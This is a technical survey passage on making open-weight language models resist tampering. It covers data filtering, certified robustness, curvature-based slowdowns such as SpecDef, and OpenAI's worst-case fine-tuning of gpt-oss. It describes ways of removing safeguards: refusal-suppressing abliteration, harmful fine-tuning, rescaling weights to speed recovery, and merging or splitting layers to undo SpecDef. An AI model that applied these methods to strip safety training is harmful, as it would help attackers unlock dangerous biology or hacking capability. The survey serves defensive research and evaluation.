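The choice of attacks can decide whether defenses look different. *INSEP* (2026) tested several defenses on a small Llama model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defense scored within 0.07 of the undefended model on StrongREJECT. Under the worst form of abliteration (the refusal-suppressing edit that Kuo and colleagues used on SEAM and TAR), the same defenses' scores spread over a range of 0.83. *INSEP* leaves harmful fine-tuning out of its main evaluation because it doesn't separate the defenses. That is sensible for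 choosing a defense against abliteration, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know about an attack that beats every defense. *INSEP* acknowledges that a defense that passes its suite may still fail against fine-tuning.

TamperBench has the opposite gap, since abliteration isn't among its nine attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that suppressing refusals inside the model substantially increased harmful answers, as did combining malicious instructions with a prewritten start to the answer. It recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before release. Casper and colleagues add pruning, merging a model with others, and several more changes that researchers haven't yet studied as attacks on tamper-resistant models.

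Like AutoAttack, TamperBench can't adapt to a particular defense. Its search can find a better learning rate but not a new loss function. A high score is therefore good evidence that a safeguard fails, but a low score would only be a reason to start building adaptive attacks.

The results also cover only safeguards that make a model refuse. Some developers instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Such a model might comply with a request and give a fluent but wrong answer, which StrongREJECT could still rate as harmful. A tester would have to check whether the answers are correct, and whether the attacker's training data had supplied the missing facts. TamperBench's software includes WMDP, which could help with the first check, but Hossain and colleagues haven't yet used the suite to test a safeguard of this kind.

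## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous text from the training data

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM all start with a model that has already learned dangerous material, and further training often brought that knowledge back. Another approach is to keep the material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker must then teach the model the subject instead of recovering what it once learned. That should take more data and more training, though how much more depends on what the model already knows about related subjects.

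*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without text about the biology that WMDP-Bio covers.

### The filter

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for that text with two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the sensitive topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way.
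2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest and removes any that seem even slightly likely to contain sensitive material.

In tests, the word search caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier lets some of those back in. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

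Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The "strong" filter removed every document the word search flagged, 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter differed only in the final stage, where it also used the classifier and removed 5.0%. An unfiltered model had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, so differences between the models should come from the data.

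### What the filtered models knew

Models can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly through shortcuts, without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. They therefore added two stricter tests. One drops those 405 questions, and the other has the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

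| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the separate ratings, the filtered models did about as well as chance (25%). They lost little or no general knowledge, unlike TAR.

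Even the unfiltered model was weak at biology. It scored 43.2% on the 868 harder questions, where Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.6%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it when it reached 50% on the full test, to save money for the filtering experiments. The filter therefore had fairly little knowledge to keep out, and the results may not carry over to a more capable model.

### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the removed topics for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text. Circuit breaking had performed best among the available defenses against tampering in earlier tests. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute to train and damaged the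 model.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the alternatives, and O'Brien and colleagues describe them as resistant for the full 10,000 steps. Filtering did worse than circuit breaking against only one kind of attack, which disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. That attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not when the model rated each answer separately.

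The best evidence that the knowledge was really missing comes from a milder test, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. RepNoise and TAR had both failed similar tests by Qi and colleagues.

O'Brien and colleagues say that filtering improves on earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten. Their 10,000 steps are hard to compare directly with earlier tests, because the number of examples per step differs. They used 16 per step, or 160,000 in total. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for at most 1,000 steps, but with up to 64 examples per step, or at most 64,000 in total. The difference in examples is therefore at least a factor of 2.5. The comparison with circuit breaking doesn't have this problem, since both kinds of model faced the same attack. However, the published curves average four runs, two with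 LoRA and two without, all at the same learning rate, so they don't show the worst case.

### Supplying what the filter removed

An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested models on them with and without each paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. The practical harm may be limited, because a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help.

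Filtering also seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and examples in the prompt misled it more easily. They suspect that removing documents does little to stop a model from being rude or compliant because neither requires specialized knowledge. In another experiment, they added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting more protection, but found no convincing benefit.

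*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to undo the filter. It estimates that one such run costs about $50, and that an attacker who already has suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

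That condition may matter more than the amount of computing required. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that dangerous data should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. They don't say how good the data has to be for an attack to work.

In other fields the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the removed proteins. This restored nearly all the lost performance. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but still under $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

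A filter may also let through data that helps a model learn the subject. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, excluded a broad class of viruses from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on some of those viruses in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, it learned to predict sequences from a closely related species it had never seen. What it learned carried over poorly to more distantly related groups.

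### Recovery time and rescaled weights

These results raise a more general question: can the absence of knowledge guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to put it there? Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that it can't. (Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, which relied on removing information.) They measure resistance by recovery time, the number of updates an attack needs to bring the harmful loss down to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

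$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\big\{t : \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_t)\big] \le \epsilon\big\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ updates, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack, including its learning rate. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices, such as the order of the examples.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, $a$. It outputs $ax$, where $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is $x$. At $a = 0$ the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ from 0 to 1, where every answer is right. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general law that a model with no information about the answer needs more than one update to recover.

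With two weights, it is possible to change the recovery time without changing anything the model does. Suppose the output is $abx$. Multiplying $a$ by 4 and dividing $b$ by 4 leaves the output the same for every $x$. Now train on a single example with $x = 1$ and a correct answer of 1. The loss and its gradients are

$$L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

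Each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other weight. The table shows both versions at a learning rate of 0.1, with starting values chosen for illustration.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ at release | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.125 |
| Output at release | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $a$ and $b$ after one update | 0.538 and 0.538 | 2.009 and 0.275 |
| Output after one update | 0.289 | 0.553 |
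| Updates needed to reach 0.9 | 16 | 4 |

In the rescaled version, $b$ is four times smaller and its steps are four times larger, so each step changes it 16 times as much relative to its size. Each step changes $a$ one-sixteenth as much. Rescaling therefore has the same effect as giving the two weights separate learning rates. Too much rescaling can make the output overshoot. With $a = 8$ and $b = 0.03125$, the first update takes the output from 0.25 to about 5, an overshoot like the one that made some attacks on TAR fail.

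Language models contain many such pairs. In their attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, two sets of weights affect the result only through their product. Anyone who downloads a model can rescale them in a single pass, without data or training.

Rosati and colleagues build their general argument on this. Rescaling changes neither a model's outputs nor the information in them, so a guarantee based only on that information must apply equally to every rescaled version. The minimum number of updates it guarantees therefore can't exceed the number the fastest version needs.

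They also tried rescaling on a small language model after an unlearning procedure. In a single run, it cut the recovery time from 280 updates to 25. The attack used the best of three learning rates, which was the highest for both versions, so an even higher rate might have helped the slower version catch up.

### Were the Deep Ignorance results an artifact?

Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, keeping 100 others for testing. One pass through the questions took 293 updates. They attacked each model as released, as well as a filtered model rescaled to learn faster and an unfiltered model rescaled to learn more slowly. The accuracies below are averages over three seeds, measured at the end of training.

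| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the faster filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model fell behind the ordinary filtered model on held-out questions and took longer to reach 60%. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artifact of how the weights were scaled, and suggest that filtering may have little or no effect. They are more careful in their discussion, where they write that the results limit what missing information can guarantee but do not show that filtering is useless.

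The careful version is right. An attacker can rescale either model, so the stronger claim requires comparing the fastest-training version of each. The supplement lists only the four conditions in the table, and none of them rescales the unfiltered model to speed up its training. Rescaling raised the filtered model's training accuracy by 10.8 points. If it raised the unfiltered model's accuracy as much, the original gap would reappear.

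Slowing the unfiltered model shows that the ranking can depend on scaling, but it gives no real protection, since an attacker can reverse the slowdown as easily as the developer applied it. This fine-tuning may also have damaged the model, because the held-out accuracy of 42.7% is well below the 52.8% that O'Brien and colleagues measured for the same model on the full test before any attack.

The filtered model that learned faster scored 54.0% on the held-out questions and the ordinary unfiltered model scored 60.0%, but this difference doesn't settle the matter. With only 100 questions, a score can easily shift by 5 points depending on which questions happened to be selected. All three seeds used the same 100 questions, so repeating the runs doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A difference of 25 updates also means little, because the researchers checked accuracy only every 25 updates.

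Rosati and colleagues' attack was also quite different from the one whose result they try to explain. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues trained for 293 updates on questions from the test itself, including the guessable ones, so a model could have improved partly by learning to spot likely answers. They used plain gradient descent at one fixed learning rate, and they note that other training methods need a separate analysis. They didn't run the longer attack on rescaled models, so they can't show that its result was an artifact.

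Still, in their results, the faster filtered model scored 54.0% on unseen questions after training on fewer than 1,200, about the same as the unfiltered model before any attack. That should worry anyone relying on a filter. Even allowing for the small test and possible shortcuts, the model reached that score much sooner than the 10,000-step figure suggests. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

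### Filters against tuned attacks

Two other studies come closer to a fair comparison because they chose the attacker's learning rate separately for each model. Both used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases worked far better before any attack. With that method, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

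They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained without the medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model protected by RMU, a standard unlearning method. The model with document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model, so document filtering was only modestly more resistant than unlearning to a tuned attack.

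In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring filtered models with about a billion parameters up to the unfiltered model's level. After document filtering alone, 0.10 million were enough. Removing individual words and phrases raised that to 0.23 million. Their own method raised it to 2.09 million by filtering documents and interrupting pretraining at regular intervals to raise the model's loss on some of the removed text. Document filtering didn't become more durable as the models grew, since the smallest, with 113 million parameters, needed 0.13 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues had found the opposite trend for proteins, so it is hard to predict how durable a filter would be in a much larger model.

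The 0.10 million tokens are about 1/3,000 of the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered when it predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered model does. A model might learn much of the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it can answer questions about them. Their suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one at the end of a much longer attack.

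Neither study rescaled the weights, and Rosati and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Those models are public, and a full-length attack costs about $50 a run. Researchers could repeat it with the learning rate and scaling tuned for each model, and score only the questions that can't be guessed. This would show how much of the reported resistance comes from the filter.

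## Proved robustness for inputs and for weights

Accuracy measured under attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. A proof of robustness also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within its assumptions. Researchers have had useful proofs for large image classifiers since about 2019. For weights, the main formal results so far show how a developer can slow fine-tuning and how an attacker can undo the slowdown.

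### Randomized smoothing

It is hard to prove anything directly about a large network. In 2019, exact methods had not scaled past networks with about 100,000 internal signals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around this by building a second classifier on top of the network and proving something about that one. The second classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

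$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\eta$ is the noise, a separate random number of typical size $\sigma$ for each color value.

Suppose the network gives the leading class with probability at least $p_A$ on the noisy copies, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every image closer to $x$ than

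$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so $R$ is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. Distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values.

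The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the network's answers can't change much on average. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst network that would still give the leading class 90% of the time before the change. It has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length $d$, that network gives the leading class with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, this is 74% at a distance of 0.32 and 50% at 0.64, where another class can be equally likely. Every other network that starts at 90% does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network's design. It doesn't use gradients either, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

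Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on its probability, allowing a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Classifying one without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier returned no answer 12% of the time.

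The noise also costs accuracy. More of it allows larger certified distances but makes the images harder to recognize, as these ImageNet results show.

| Certified distance | Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and certified at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Attacks outside the guarantee

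These distances are small. A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The standard CIFAR-10 attack may change all 3,072 color values by 8/255, which gives a length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, well outside the example's radius of 0.64. Rotating an image or pasting a sticker onto it can also easily exceed the limit. The classifier may still get such images right, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

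Even inside the radius, the guarantee is only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. An attacker can also make the classifier decline to answer much more often by pushing images toward a near-tie between two classes.

For text, the certified regions are even smaller in practice. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applied smoothing to a GPT-4o-based detector of harmful requests and certified it against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens, although an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

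### The same proof applied to weights

The mathematics of smoothing works for any list of numbers, including weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add noise to a model's weights and consider its average safety score, from 0 to 1. If the score is $p$ before fine-tuning, then afterwards it is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

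where $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2$ is the straight-line length of the change in the weights. This holds for any fine-tuning data and any training method. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established a score of at least 0.9 with noise of size 0.003. The formula then guarantees a score above 0.5 only for changes shorter than $0.003 \times 1.28$, or about 0.0038.

Fine-tuning exceeds that limit almost immediately. If one training step moves each of 7 billion weights by a millionth, the change has length $10^{-6} \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.084$, more than 20 times the limit. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose and show that it improves in proportion to the noise a model can tolerate.

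A larger radius would not solve the problem, because a limit on the size of the change suits images but an attacker can change the weights by any amount if the model stays useful. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy version of the model. The owner of an image classifier can add noise to every input, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can run it without noise.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that testing random weight changes reveals little about the effects of deliberately chosen ones. With noise of size 0.01, they were 99% confident that over 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged. But ten steps of harmful fine-tuning broke its refusals and left its other abilities intact. Tolerance to noise may be more useful against accidental damage. When they pretrained a small model with noisy weights, later fine-tuning on ordinary data harmed its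 existing abilities less.

Other recent certificates for weights depend on the cooperation of whoever updates the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region of weights in which a model provably meets a specification, then move each update back into that region. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does the same for systems trained by reinforcement learning, and notes that one common way of computing such regions gives looser bounds as networks get deeper. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) uses cryptography to prove that an update stayed within declared limits without revealing the new weights. These methods could help a developer who wants to update a model safely, or a customer who wants to check a supplier's work, but they don't stop an attacker, who will skip the extra step.

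### Slowing fine-tuning through curvature

The attacker's work is a more promising quantity to control. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to increase the number of training steps an attacker needs by changing the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. High curvature forces an attacker to take small steps. In the one-weight example used to explain TAR's failures, the loss was $\tfrac{a}{2}w^2$, its curvature was $a$, and training diverged if the learning rate exceeded $2/a$. A network has a different curvature in each direction, and the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them.

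For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after about

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps. $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, $\theta_0$ is the released weights, and $\theta_*$ is the weights at the bottom of the bowl. Raising $L$ by a factor of 10,000 therefore multiplies the number by 100. For ordinary gradient descent on a loss that is smooth but not bowl-shaped, the corresponding formula grows with the square of $L$.

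Measuring the curvature of a large model directly takes too much computation, so Rosati and colleagues bound it using the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. They prove that the largest curvature is at least $q\,\sigma_1(B)$, where $\sigma_1(B)$ is the largest singular value of one weight matrix $B$, and $q$ depends on the rest of the network and on how well its matrices line up with $B$. As long as $q$ is not zero, a developer can raise the curvature as far as they like by increasing $\sigma_1(B)$.

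The SpecDef method multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a large number, such as 10,000. It inserts a new layer next to each of these to shrink the corresponding directions by the same factor. The two cancel, so the model's outputs don't change. Altering ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

The two-weight model from the discussion of *Deep Ignorance* shows the effect. Its output is $ab$ when the input is 1, and the correct answer is 1. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.5, multiplying $a$ by 10,000 and dividing $b$ by 10,000 leaves the output at 0.25. But with a learning rate of 0.00001, one training step then changes the output to about 188, and a second changes it to about −46,500.

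The attacker could lower the learning rate, as with TAR, but here it would have to be below $8 \times 10^{-8}$. If another part of the model had a curvature of 1, training at that rate would take almost nine million steps to move that part halfway to its target. Rounding may also erase such tiny updates.

### What the theory and the tests cover

The formulas give a number of steps that is enough for any loss of a certain kind, but a particular attack may need fewer. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ reaches the right answer in a single step, despite the enormous curvature. SpecDef's theorem therefore guarantees high curvature, but not that every attack on a released model will be slow.

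The theory mainly covers gradient descent and its accelerated form, and extends to methods that also use curvature. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology, fine-tuning without SpecDef raised WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60% in an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000 in five layers, every fine-tuning run ruined the model within about 10 to 20 steps. SpecDef itself changed scores on ordinary tests by no more than about one point, even at much larger multipliers.

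Protecting refusals took a larger multiplier. At 10,000, some attacks still produced a harmful model that hadn't collapsed, while at a million all attacks failed. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average attack from 293 steps to 33. Harmfulness ended at 67%, although at least one of the three models was badly damaged. Attacks using Muon, an optimizer that takes some account of curvature, also became faster at that setting but failed at a multiplier of 100,000.

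The same experiments also covered older safeguards. TAR resisted the attack at the lowest of five learning rates, but at the other four the model's accuracy passed 60% in 66 to 126 steps on average. The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at one learning rate, but passed 60% in about 126 steps at a rate three times higher.

Rosati and colleagues recommend controls like SpecDef for preventing accidents, but SpecDef also stops customers from training the model for harmless purposes. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combine bounds on curvature with flat regions of the loss, and report that their models resist harmful fine-tuning while remaining largely trainable for other purposes. Their evidence of resistance comes from experiments; the bounds apply to the curvature, which doesn't by itself determine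 how long an attack takes.

### Undoing the slowdown

Someone who knows how SpecDef works can multiply each inserted layer back into its neighbor. Two consecutive matrices with nothing between them are equivalent to one matrix, so the multiplication restores the original layer. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They did not try to hide the inserted layers because they had found a more general attack that would work even if the layers were hidden.

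That attack splits each enlarged layer into several layers with smaller stretching factors, so a factor of a million becomes three factors of 100. For a network with $n$ layers, adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers is enough to reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. When SpecDef had altered only one layer, the attack worked once each layer's factor was about 316 or less, and it failed at 1,000. Raising the multiplier from $10^5$ to $10^9$ only increased the number of layers the attacker had to add from one to three.

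Altering every layer increased the computing resources the attack needed. On a small model with 360 million parameters, undoing multipliers of $10^5$, $10^6$ and $10^7$ took about four, six and ten times as many parameters. For $10^7$, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a home computer with a good graphics card can still handle. The same multiples would be harder to handle for a very large model.

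But the theorem gives an amount of work that is enough for the attacker, and doesn't rule out attacks that need less. Rosati and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with their own point that an attacker can merge SpecDef's layers.

They also prove, under standard assumptions about the data and the network, that only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs. Their attack therefore applies to all defenses that raise curvature this way. They extend the conclusion to any safeguard that works by maximizing the attacker's training time, which goes further than the proof. They set aside other ways of slowing an attacker, such as starting farther from harmful weights, mainly because earlier research had found them ineffective.

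A breakable lock could still have legal value. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper from 2025 by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, compares the method to the digital locks on films and music, which are illegal to bypass in many countries. A similar ban might deter a company, but probably not someone already planning a serious crime.

### What a weight certificate would have to bound

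In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues define a certificate as a lower bound on recovery time that holds for every attack in a stated family. A version based on cost, with a utility condition, would look like this:

$$B \;\le\; \min_{\mathcal{A}}\;\text{cost}(\mathcal{A}) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\mathcal{A}}) \le \epsilon,\quad U(\theta_{\mathcal{A}}) \ge \tau$$

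The minimum is over the attacks $\mathcal{A}$ in the family, and $\theta_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the weights that attack $\mathcal{A}$ produces. The certificate guarantees that nobody using those attacks can get a model that is both harmful and useful for less than $B$.

The family has to include preparation that takes little computation, such as rescaling weights or merging and splitting layers, because an attacker will use whichever equivalent version of the model trains fastest. The measure of attack effort should be total computation, since an attack can take fewer steps by doing more computation in each one.

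The bound must also hold throughout the attack. Suppose the harmful loss starts at 5, the attacker needs to lower it to 1, and no permitted step can lower it by more than 0.001. The attack then takes at least 4,000 steps. But that limit would have to hold at every set of weights the attacker could reach, and measuring the released model can't establish that. The certificate would also need to limit the length of each step, because a single long step might reach harmful weights.

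A bound on training would not cover attacks that involve no training. Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers from models protected by SEAM and TAR without any gradient steps. SpecDef doesn't change a model's outputs, so a prompt that gets harmful answers from the original model will also get them from the protected one. Even a complete certificate would apply only to the first successful attacker, who could publish the modified weights for everyone else to download.

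None of these results provides such a bound for a full-sized language model. Rosati and colleagues cite a July 2026 follow-up on controlling curvature for particular kinds of data, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* proves that editing a model can be harder without a secret key than with it, but only for a two-layer linear model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls mathematical guarantees promising but says nobody has demonstrated them on frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that no current method offers hard guarantees of safety for open-weight models.

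## gpt-oss: measuring the model with its safeguards removed

Nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will survive tampering, so a developer can assume that someone will remove it, then measure what the model can do without it. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and compared the result with other models.

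### What the study had to estimate

The number that matters is the highest capability an attacker could reach:

$$\max_{\theta'\in\mathcal{R}(B)} C(\theta')$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(B)$ is the set of weights an attacker with budget $B$ can reach from the released ones, and $C$ is a score on dangerous tasks. As with attacks on a defense, a tester's result is only a lower bound on the maximum of $C$ over $\mathcal{R}(B)$, so weak fine-tuning makes a release look safer than it is.

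OpenAI wanted to know whether the maximum reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but lacks the expertise and computing to train a comparable model from scratch. The computing budget is still generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. At that price, even $1 million would buy about a quarter as much computing.

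### Removing refusals and adding skills

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI's refusal training therefore did not withstand this attack.

For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions. Early tests had shown that it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training on that task. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

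### Biology

The released model scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, so testing only the released version would have understated what the model could do.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this kind of difference a safety gap. They measured it in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that it grew with model size.

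The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Above (about 20%) | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above a strong individual (63%), not above the experts' consensus (80%) | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
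| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | Below (54%) | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | Below (36.4%) | Below | Clearly above all three |

Wallace and colleagues summarize this as performance below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. But on four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. If so, its distance from High depends on how close o3 was. The study did not compare the fine-tuned model with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology.

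### Hacking

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and ended three points below o3's score in the model card. The team also tested the models in five emulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of them unaided. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether any model succeeded with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some did, but OpenAI states in the model card that none did.

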